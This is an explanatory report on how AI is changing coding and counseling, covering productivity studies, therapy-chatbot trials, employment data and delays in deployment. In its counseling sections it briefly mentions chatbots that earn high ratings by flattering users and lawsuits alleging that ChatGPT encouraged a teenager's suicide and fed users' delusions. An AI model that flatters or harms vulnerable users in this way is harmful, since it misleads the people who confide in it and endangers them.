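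More importantly, the models' scores can agree and all be wrong. A good test would be to train AI on a sample of tasks and see whether it improved faster on those with high scores. Without such a test, the index is an informed guess about training, made by models that learned from what people write about the subject. It is still the most relevant of these indices to the dispute over checkable work, since it is at least based on what makes practice possible.

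Exposure scores also don't measure when an occupation will change. Eloundou and colleagues declined to predict when any of the effects would arrive, and their raters had the GPT-3.5 generation of models in mind. The instructions for the RL Feasibility Index allow for methods that could plausibly exist within five years, so two tasks with the same score could become trainable years apart. The score also leaves out the cost of building the training environment, which may not be worth paying for a small or badly paid occupation.

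OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) considers whether AI can do much of the work in 921 occupations, but also whether people remain essential and whether lower prices would increase demand. For example, a customer may want a human counselor even if an AI could do the job, and companies may order more software if it becomes cheaper.

### Have exposed jobs started to shrink?

If exposure matters for jobs, employment should eventually grow more slowly in highly exposed occupations. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which analyzed payroll records for millions of US workers. It found that since the release of ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen behind employment of the same age group in other occupations.

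An August 2026 revision of the study added data through June. Its summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), puts the gap at 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, so about half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

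The gap seems to come from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them losing or leaving their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment has been flat or rising. The pattern remains when technology companies and computing jobs are excluded, so it isn't just a slump in the software industry.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown AI caused any of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring are in the same direction but depend more on the details of the analysis than before.

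Other studies cast stronger doubt on the connection with AI, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) suggests. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored 19,265 tasks by how much of the work is execution (producing a first version) rather than evaluation (judging whether it is right). Employment in white-collar occupations heavy in execution has grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022. AI may still have an effect, but a slow decline in these jobs may partly reflect an older trend.

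Using its own measure of exposure, Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. But it found that 22- to 25-year-olds had become 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this was barely statistically significant. Its measure was also slightly related to official forecasts, in which an occupation's expected growth by 2034 is 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure. The 2023 exposure scores had no such relationship, which suggests that actual use may be a better guide than AI's theoretical abilities to which jobs will change.

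Even if AI did cause the gap, that would not show that checkable work changes first. The largest declines among young workers are in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. Codified knowledge includes much of what a counseling student reads, as well as software tests and payroll rules. Language models learn it by predicting text, whether or not anyone can check the answers automatically. The study also measures the gap from November 2022, almost two years before the first well-known reasoning models, so training with verifiable rewards cannot have caused the early part of it.

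## How have coding and counseling changed so far?

AI has spread quickly in both coding and counseling, but researchers know far more about what it has done for coding. They can measure how much code programmers produce with it and test whether the code works. Millions of people talk to chatbots about their troubles, but nobody has a reliable way to measure whether this helps them.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

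The best-known experiment on coding with AI found that it slowed programmers down. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The programmers thought AI had saved them time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

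METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first one now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both results could be due to chance. But METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped more than this, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to their reluctance. Some programmers ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

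The refusals show how much programmers value AI, but not how much time it saves them, since the programmers in the first experiment also thought it was saving them time.

Surveys have the same weakness. Early in 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their output. They typically said they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for a project that doesn't really need one. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the earlier programmers had been.

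*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used company records rather than opinions to study tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Those who started using coding agents in January 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) than the researchers would have expected without the agents, and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents studied, and the engineers chose whether to use one. However, the adopters were probably not already speeding up, because the researchers found no gain when they repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025.

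AI agents have increased the amount of code programmers write more than the number of tasks they finish. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The rise in finished tasks was small enough to be due to chance, and the study rules out a rise of more than 12%. The main obstacle was code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it goes into the product. Reviewers took longer, asked for revisions more often and left more comments.

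MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes an even steeper drop in another study. Programmers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. More apps reached the app stores, but total downloads and reviews didn't increase.

We would roughly expect this if AI improves fastest at work that can be checked. Writing code that passes tests has become much faster, and work is now piling up for the people who have to judge whether the code is good or worth having.

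### Rewriting a program that already works

AI has made the biggest difference in large rewrites. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes having Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job took 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak, and would have cost about $165,000 at the public price. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and says the team would never have done it by hand.

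Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had early access to an unreleased model and a reason to want the project to look good. But Bun is open source, and anyone can run the result.

The rewrite depended on Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. Bun's programmers had written them in a third language, so the same tests could run on the old version and the new one. This gave Claude something close to an answer key for the whole program. Sumner also had other copies of Claude look for mistakes in each piece of new code, and merged the new version only when every test passed on every type of computer.

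Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known bugs. One came from a line of code that looked almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always ran it, but Rust leaves it out of the version released to users, so the bug didn't appear in the programmers' test copies. The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. In one heavy test, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes in the old Bun to 0.6 in the new one.

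GitHub carried out a similar project more cautiously. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), it moved more than 800,000 lines of the software behind its Copilot agent to Rust in about 14.5 weeks. It split the work into 128 pull requests, had people review them, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Toub writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was too expensive before agents.

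Both projects had a rare advantage, because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Most software projects start without one.

### What tests still miss

Suppose the shop owner asks for a program that sorts her orders by date, meaning the delivery date. An agent writes one that sorts them by the date customers placed them, and the program passes all the tests the agent wrote. The tests can't catch the mistake because they are based on the same misunderstanding, and she may not notice it until the shop misses a delivery. To get the requirements right, someone has to ask her good questions and notice what she leaves out, which is closer to counseling than to programming.

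Design is hard to check for a different reason. A test on the first day cannot show which design will be easier to maintain in three years. For example, if a shop's program keeps customers' addresses in the same file as their orders, it works until a customer moves house and the shop needs both the old address and the new one.

Maintainability, or how easy code is to change, has the same problem. *SWE-CI* (2026) cites estimates that maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's total cost, and points out that a clumsy fix and a clean one can pass the same tests. A project's maintainers can often tell the difference. METR (2026) had maintainers review AI-written changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and they would have rejected about half. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to comments, so the result is better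 evidence of how to interpret the benchmark than of what agents can do.

Some newer studies test maintainability directly. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) starts with two working versions of the same feature, one by a person and one by an agent, and has an agent make the next change to each. The change sometimes works on the person's version but fails on the agent's, and the paper suggests that these problems build up as people reuse and extend the code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) also finds that agents do worse when building on their own earlier code than on code by human developers.

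An earlier randomized trial, *Echoes of AI* (2025), found no reliable difference between code written with an AI assistant and code written without one in how easily other people could extend it. The first programmer's knowledge of the language mattered more. The studies may not conflict, since a programmer using an assistant stays in charge of each piece of code, while one using an agent often doesn't.

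These experiments also suggest how developers could train agents to write maintainable code. A computer can check whether the next change works, so a developer could reward an agent for code that is still easy to change ten steps later. This training would be slow and expensive, but it would not need a human judge. Training agents to work out requirements is harder, because only the shop owner knows what the software should do.

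### How do researchers tell whether counseling worked?

Counseling studies mostly rely on symptom questionnaires. On the PHQ-9, the usual one for depression, people rate how often they have been bothered over the past two weeks by nine problems, including poor sleep and thoughts of self-harm. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. The GAD-7 uses the same format for anxiety, with seven questions.

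The scores are noisy. The man who has slept badly since his divorce may score higher after a week of arguments with his former wife, and lower after a holiday. People also tend to join a study when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. A trial needs a comparison group to account for both effects.

Researchers also ask clients to rate their relationship with the counselor, usually by how much they trust the counselor and agree with them about what they are working on. Clients who rate their relationship with a human therapist highly tend to do better. This is less clear for chatbots, since a model can get high ratings by flattering people.

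Dropout is easy to count but hard to interpret, because a user might stop opening the app after getting better or after giving up on it. Dropout can also make a product look better than it is. If 60 of 100 users finish a program and improve by 6 points on average, while the 40 who leave don't improve, the average gain is 3.6 points, but a study of only the finishers would report 6. Companies therefore have good reason to keep people using their programs. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Limbic, a company in this business, ran a randomized trial aimed at increasing use, described in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. But using a program more doesn't guarantee that people will feel better, and with a companion chatbot it may make them feel worse.

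The outcomes that matter most, such as suicide attempts and hospital stays, are too rare for most trials to measure. Suppose a chatbot causes a crisis in one user in 1,000. There would be an 82% chance that no one in a 200-user trial had such a crisis, but among eight million users there would be about 8,000.

### What the trials have found

Most of the older evidence concerns chatbots that were much simpler than today's. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots built on this common form of talking therapy. Depression consistently improved in the short term, while the results for anxiety were mixed. In the first randomized trial, college students used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks, while a comparison group received only information. The Woebot group's depression scores ended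 up about 0.44 standard deviations better than the comparison group's, but there was no significant difference in anxiety.

Woebot worked largely from scripts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* that most reviews had covered chatbots that follow rules or choose from prepared replies. We can learn little from those reviews about a model that writes its own replies.

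*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of a generative chatbot, which *The Digital Mirror* also describes. The 210 patients were adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, while the others went on a waiting list.

Depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The effect size was about 0.85 after four weeks, which means the average Therabot user was doing better than about 80% of the people on the waiting list. It was about 0.90 at a follow-up four weeks later. Users rated their relationship with Therabot about as highly as clients rate theirs with human therapists.

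This is a large effect, but a waiting list is a weak comparison. People on it know they are getting no treatment, and the trial can't show whether they would have gained as much from keeping a diary or chatting with ChatGPT. Clinicians and researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be in danger or Therabot gave bad advice, a protection that most people who confide in a chatbot don't have.

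Kuta and colleagues set a harder test by including ChatGPT, but they had only about 60 people in each group and called the trial a pilot. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 standard deviations or more, and two good chatbots probably differ by much less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a developer would need about 390 people in each group and would have to repeat the trial for each new model.

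Trials of therapy chatbots are accumulating slowly. For *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) searched nine databases up to late August 2026 and found ten studies that met their criteria.

Longer studies of everyday use are less encouraging than the trials. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes research that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that talking to a chatbot did not make them less lonely. This doesn't contradict the Therabot result, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to use chatbots and loneliness is not the same as depression. But a year of ordinary use is closer to what most people do than a month of supervised treatment.

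### How many people use AI for each?

Programmers use AI for a large share of their work. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, Google said in 2026 that AI generated, and engineers approved, 75% of its new code, up from just over a quarter in late 2024. At the payments company Stripe, agents write all the code in more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week.

Many people, especially young ones, also use AI for something like counseling. The Washington Times (2026) reported a study by the research organization RAND in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or roughly 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Most of them hadn't told anyone. The share was 13.1% a year earlier.

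Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) gives a similar figure from another survey, in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for personal and relational support. It also cites research by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that found young people who reported loneliness were more likely to use AI for social and emotional support. A single survey can't show whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier.

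Most users seem satisfied. In a survey by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research center at Elon University, 59% of people who use AI companions agreed that AI gives them the support they need, and 43% agreed that it understands them as a person. Others are more doubtful. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of US adults, 49% of those under 30 thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people seeking support for loneliness, and 23% thought the reverse. The same age group was almost evenly split on support for stress.

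None of these surveys can show whether the users got better. A counseling chatbot can spread just because people like it, even if it doesn't help them. Coding tools also spread partly because people like them, but programmers soon find out when the code doesn't run. So use has grown quickly in both fields, but measured ability has clearly grown only in coding.

### What has changed for programmers and counselors?

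Programmers now spend less of their time writing code and more of it directing agents and checking the output. So far this has not visibly reduced the number of programmers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents, and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. Their estimate for engineers alone was much less precise and could not rule out a 13% fall.

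Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents and found little sign that they had become careless. They wrote somewhat more tests, and their descriptions of changes were 77% longer, though an AI may have written some of those descriptions. Their reviews became quicker and less detailed, but so did reviews in projects without agents.

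Programmers who use AI agents may understand less of their own code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited the code directly, and the others used a chatbot that only gave short, general examples. The agent group made better games in less time, but did much worse on questions about how their code worked. When both groups then had to add features without the agent, the students who had used it did only slightly better, and that small advantage came from starting with a better game. They still preferred the agent, even though they said they understood less. So users' approval can be misleading in coding as well, although here a short quiz was enough to reveal the problem.

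Much less is known about counselors. In the American Psychological Association's 2025 survey of its practitioners, 56% of psychologists had used AI in their work at least once in the past year, up from 29% the year before. That includes writing emails, so it is little evidence of how their work with clients has changed. Chatbots also may not be taking many of their clients. Hopelab cites a national survey in which about one in eight young people with mental health struggles had discussed them with generative AI, and those who had trouble getting care were the most likely to do so. Many of them would otherwise have talked to nobody, so AI counseling could grow a lot without counselors losing work.

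### Harms, lawsuits and laws

The known harms of AI coding are mostly faults in the software. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual developers produced more with AI, but bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than their output. Some of these faults may be serious for people who depend on the software, but a company can usually see in its logs that something broke, trace it to a particular change and undo that change.

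Harm from a conversation is much harder to trace. A transcript can show that a chatbot told someone his family was plotting against him, but not what he would have done without the chatbot. Many of these cases come to light through lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Other families have since filed similar suits against OpenAI, some over delusions, and families have also sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. OpenAI has announced protections for young users, including parental controls.

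These are allegations, and even if a court accepts every one, lawsuits can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. Suppose a chatbot talks 1,000 people out of hurting themselves and encourages ten others to do it. The ten cases may end up in court, but nobody will hear about the 1,000. Harm can also go unnoticed, since a family may never learn that someone had been talking to a chatbot.

Some US states have begun to regulate AI counseling. In August 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. These professionals may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own, and violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. Nevada forbids companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care, and Utah requires mental health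 chatbots to tell users that they are not human. California and New York require companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

The therapy bans cover products that companies offer as therapy. They probably don't cover general chatbots that aren't presented as therapists, and the RAND survey asked about such chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. A ban may therefore stop a company from selling something like Therabot, which has at least been through a trial, while teenagers keep confiding in chatbots that nobody has tested as counselors.

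### Which parts of counseling can a machine check?

The contrast between coding and counseling is less sharp for two parts of a counselor's work, risk screening and notes.

A risk screener reads a client's messages and alerts someone if the client may be in danger. Developers can test it in seconds on messages that clinicians have already labeled, so they can measure its progress almost as easily as progress in coding. Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations mention thoughts of suicide, and a screener catches 90% of them while raising a false alarm on 5% of the rest. It flags 180 of the 200 conversations and 490 others, so about a quarter of its alarms are real. If a new version cuts the false alarm rate to 1% and still catches 90%, that share rises to nearly two-thirds.

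But this only tests whether the screener recognizes what people say. It is far harder to predict whether the man who cannot sleep will hurt himself, and clinicians are not good at it either. If a counselor responds to an alarm and the person comes to no harm, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false or the response worked.

Session notes are easier still, because someone can compare a note with a recording and check whether it gives the right dose of the man's sleeping pills and the right date for his next appointment. This paperwork is probably one reason counselors score above the median in the index of what AI could learn. But deciding what belongs in the note takes judgment. A perfectly accurate summary might leave out the man's passing mention that he has stopped calling his brother, which a good counselor might write down.

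The law can restrict AI even on tasks where a machine can check the results. Illinois lets counselors use AI for notes and scheduling but forbids them to use it to detect emotions or mental states. That may rule out some kinds of risk screening, one of the few parts of counseling where developers could show steady improvement. Meanwhile, people continue to have counseling conversations with general chatbots, though nobody can score those conversations.

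## What delays deployment once a model is capable?

Deployment lag is the time between a model being able to do a task and people doing the task differently in practice. An AI that reads hospital scans can be good enough for years before a hospital uses it, whereas millions of people talked to general chatbots about their personal problems without waiting for anyone to approve that use. The lag varies so much between domains that AI could change one domain before another even if it became capable in the other first. Automated research would shorten some of these delays but hardly affect others.

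### Is there enough of the task to repay the cost?

A firm usually has to spend money before AI does useful work on a task. It may need to collect examples, adapt a model to them, connect the model to the firm's records and check the results. These costs are about the same whether three people or three thousand do the task.

*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which automating a task pays off only if a firm does enough of it to justify the fixed cost. Even if two tasks are equally easy for AI, only the more common one may be worth automating.

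Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a small bakery that considers using computer vision (AI that interprets images) to check its ingredients. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of the work of its five bakers, who each cost $48,000 a year. A perfect system would therefore save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost.

The number of bakers at which such a system breaks even is

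$$n = \frac{F}{T \times (w - c)}$$

where *F* is the fixed cost, *T* is how many years the system lasts, *w* is the yearly pay it saves per baker and *c* is its yearly running cost per baker. Here *w* is 6% of $48,000, or $2,880. Suppose the system costs $250,000 to set up, lasts five years and costs $380 a year per baker to run. It then breaks even at 20 bakers, so an industrial bakery would buy it and the small one would not.

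If automated researchers made the system ten times cheaper to set up, two bakers would be enough. A supplier could also build the system once and sell it to 100 small bakeries, which would each cover only $2,500 of the fixed cost. Brookings estimates that, at 2022 wages, automation made financial sense for 23% of the work that computer vision could do, measured by pay. It estimates that this share could reach 88% if suppliers spread the cost by serving whole industries at competitive prices.

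Lashkari and colleagues project that 23% of US firms will use computer vision by 2035. They expect those firms to employ 60% of workers, because large firms can recover the fixed cost first. They attribute about 63% of the variation in AI's advantage across tasks to scale. An earlier draft of *AI and Scale* put that share at about three-quarters, so the estimate depends on details of the analysis.

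These estimates are for AI that a firm had to train or adapt for each task. General models have made many fixed costs much smaller. For example, a baker can now photograph a sack of flour and ask a chatbot about it. But a firm still has a large fixed cost if the AI needs access to private records or if someone has to prove that it is safe. A clinical trial costs about as much for a rare disorder as for a common one, so a company would probably test an AI counselor for insomnia long before one for a rare phobia, even if the model were equally good at both.

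### Data that comes only from use

Reed argued that much of the data AI needs will come only from real use. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) turns a similar idea into a mathematical model of the whole economy. In this model, each task goes to people or AI, whichever is cheaper. Doing a task produces data, which makes AI more productive at that task and, to some extent, at related ones. Better AI then takes on more of the work and produces more data.

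Farboodi and colleagues consider an economy with a "core" of tasks that have plenty of data and learn a lot from one another, such as software, and a "periphery" that contains everything else. The data that AI can use for a task in the periphery is

$$A_P = w_{CP} D_C + w_{PP} D_P$$

where *D* is the amount of data each group has produced and each *w* is the share of it that is useful for the periphery. AI's productivity is proportional to this total raised to a power *η*, which is less than 1 because extra data helps less and less.

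Suppose coding has produced 1,000 units of data and counseling has produced 10. Counseling can use all of its own data but only 1% of coding's, so it has 20 useful units. If coding's data doubles, counseling's useful data rises to 30. With *η* at 0.2, the value in one of the paper's simulations, AI becomes about 15% more productive at coding and 8% more productive at counseling.

Competition for computing power can widen the gap. As AI becomes better at coding, companies earn more by using their computing power for coding, so a strong feedback loop in the core can delay automation elsewhere. In the model, however, this happens only if people can easily replace the periphery's output with more of the core's. If people need both, cheap software makes everything else relatively more valuable, so automating the rest becomes profitable sooner.

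Farboodi and colleagues also find that the last tasks take a very long time to automate. In their basic version, without spillovers between tasks, the share of tasks that people still do eventually shrinks in proportion to

$$t^{-\eta/(1-\eta)}$$

where *t* is time. When *η* is 0.2, the exponent is −0.25, so halving the remaining share takes 16 times as long as it took to reach it. This sounds more reassuring for workers than it is. In the paper's example, the slowdown begins only when AI already does about 95% of tasks, and the calculation assumes that the stock of machines never grows.

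The model leaves out training that doesn't require customers, such as training on old bug fixes, so it overstates how much coding depends on new data from use. In counseling, by contrast, chatbots have an enormous number of conversations about people's troubles, but the companies rarely learn what happened to those people afterward.

### One slow step can hold up the rest

Even if AI does a task perfectly, the benefit may be small because the work around it is still slow. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these slow tasks "weak links" and calculate how much they could limit economic growth. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, total output would be multiplied by

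$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential and output stays finite.

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. Free, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2% if *σ* is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also imagine AI doing half of all paid labor, worth about a third of the economy. Output would then rise by only 18%, because people would still have to do the other half.

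The size of these gains depends heavily on *σ*. At 0.75, automating the same third of the economy would more than triple output. The 2% figure also covers only what software does today, and much of the value of cheap software might come from doing work that people now do by hand. Still, the basic idea explains how a domain can improve enormously without changing the rest of life much.

It also applies within a single workplace. An AI may read a scan in seconds, but the patient still waits three months for a specialist. To benefit from the faster reading, the hospital might have to hire more specialists or let nurses act on some results. Demirer, Horton and colleagues expect AI's largest gains to come from such reorganization, and to come later than those from automating existing tasks. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* adds that when AI takes over some of a job's tasks,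 the remaining ones may grow or change, so a list of automated tasks is a poor predictor of what happens to the job.

Software security shows how much one slow step can matter, even in the domain where AI is strongest. AI has become very good at finding security flaws, and a computer can often confirm them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase from 2025 to AI.

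Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. Someone has to confirm the report, change the code without breaking anything else and release a new version, and then customers have to install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found. The list marked 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the people who maintain the software. So about 4% had a confirmed fix, although many of the reports may have been too recent for anyone to have dealt with them.

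A large company can fix security flaws much faster than a small open-source project. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026). Microsoft can assign paid staff and AI agents to the job, while a small project may depend on a few volunteers. Automated research could shorten the delay for small projects by producing agents that write reliable fixes, but the volunteers would still have to decide whether to trust them.

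Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests. But that share has hardly changed while the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled, which implies that the number exploited has more than doubled too. Finding flaws faster makes people safer only if someone fixes the ones attackers would otherwise exploit.

### Driverless cars and the cost of a mistake

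The cost of a mistake can matter more than how often AI makes one. Suppose a person handles a case for $50 and AI handles it for $1, but AI makes one extra serious mistake in every 1,000 cases. AI saves $49,000 over those 1,000 cases, so it is worth using only if the extra mistake costs less than that. A missed tumor may cost far more than $49,000, while a dull advertising slogan costs far less.

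How quickly AI is deployed also depends on who bears the consequences of its mistakes. A hospital that could be sued over a missed tumor will take that risk into account, and so will a doctor who could lose a license. When someone confides in a general chatbot, much of the damage from bad advice falls on that person or their family, which is one reason such use can spread quickly even if it does harm. Licensing rules can also exclude AI however well it performs, as the Illinois therapy law does.

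Driverless cars have already passed a demanding test on public roads. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Its cars give more than half a million rides a week. Although Waymo did the analysis itself, moderate errors in the comparison would not erase such a large difference.

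Yet on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

The restriction seems hard to justify on the crash rate alone, because a ban would probably mean more injuries if the same cars would otherwise replace human drivers on the same roads. But an average over 270 million miles shows little about how the cars handle a rare situation at high speed, and ignoring a police roadblock is a worrying failure even when it causes no harm. The mileage is also too small to show much about deaths, although it shows a lot about injuries. A little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on US roads,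 so we would expect only about three deaths over the distance Waymo analyzed.

A mistake in Waymo's software can also affect every car that runs it, whereas the authorities can deal with a bad human driver by taking away one license. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reported that the company did not yet have a fix for one of its two recalls. Shared software has an advantage too, because a good fix reaches every car, and there is no equivalent way to correct all human drivers.

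Automated research could give Waymo a better driving model and a more realistic simulator, which would help it prepare for construction closures. Regulators would still want to see the new version drive on real roads. If each new version needed 100 million miles of driving as evidence, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would take almost a year to complete them, however quickly AI researchers had written the software.

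### Medicines have to wait for patients

Drug development has an even firmer limit, because nobody can speed up a patient's illness. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug it found with the help of AI and hopes will treat scarring of the lungs. Regulators usually require a Phase 3 trial, which is large and late-stage, before they approve a drug. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026).

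That means 2029 or 2030. By then, the AI that helped find the drug will be very old. A better model cannot replace the trial, because the trial tests whether the drug slows a disease that develops over months and years in people who differ from one another.

Suppose it takes four years to find a promising drug and eight to test it. If AI cut the search to a week, the total would fall from 12 years to just over eight. AI could also help a company choose drugs that are more likely to work. If better choices raised the share of drugs in trials that reach patients from, say, one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. So automated research might greatly increase the number of new drugs, though each might still take several years to reach patients.

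AI could also shorten some trials. It might find a blood test that predicts after three months what will happen to a patient's lungs after a year. Researchers would first have to follow some patients for the full year to show that the prediction is right, but many later trials could then use the faster test.

Laboratory medicine may therefore change rapidly long before patients notice any difference. Hospitals can also start using AI to write letters without waiting for better drugs.

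### How quickly are people and firms adopting AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects of AI to take decades because institutions will keep diffusion slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Rentosertib and the freeway ban fit this view well.

Consumers have adopted AI much faster. By late 2024, AI tools had spread among US adults faster than personal computers or the internet had at a comparable stage, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* describes an estimate that generative AI spread through workplaces about as fast as computers had after the IBM PC. These comparisons somewhat favor AI, since people had to buy a computer, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

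Businesses are also adopting AI quickly. The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of them every two weeks about their AI use. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The figure jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that it had reached 24.6% by early October 2026.

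Comparisons over time need some care because the survey question keeps changing. An executive order led the U.S. Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its October survey (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first result with the new wording was 24.2%, so the change seems to have made little difference.

The Bureau's figures also show how much adoption varies by industry. This table combines figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) with Kent Applied's health care figure from the same survey, which ended on May 3, 2026.

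| Industry | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks |
| --- | --- |
| Information, including software and publishing | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% |
| All industries | 19.8% |
| Retail | About 14% |

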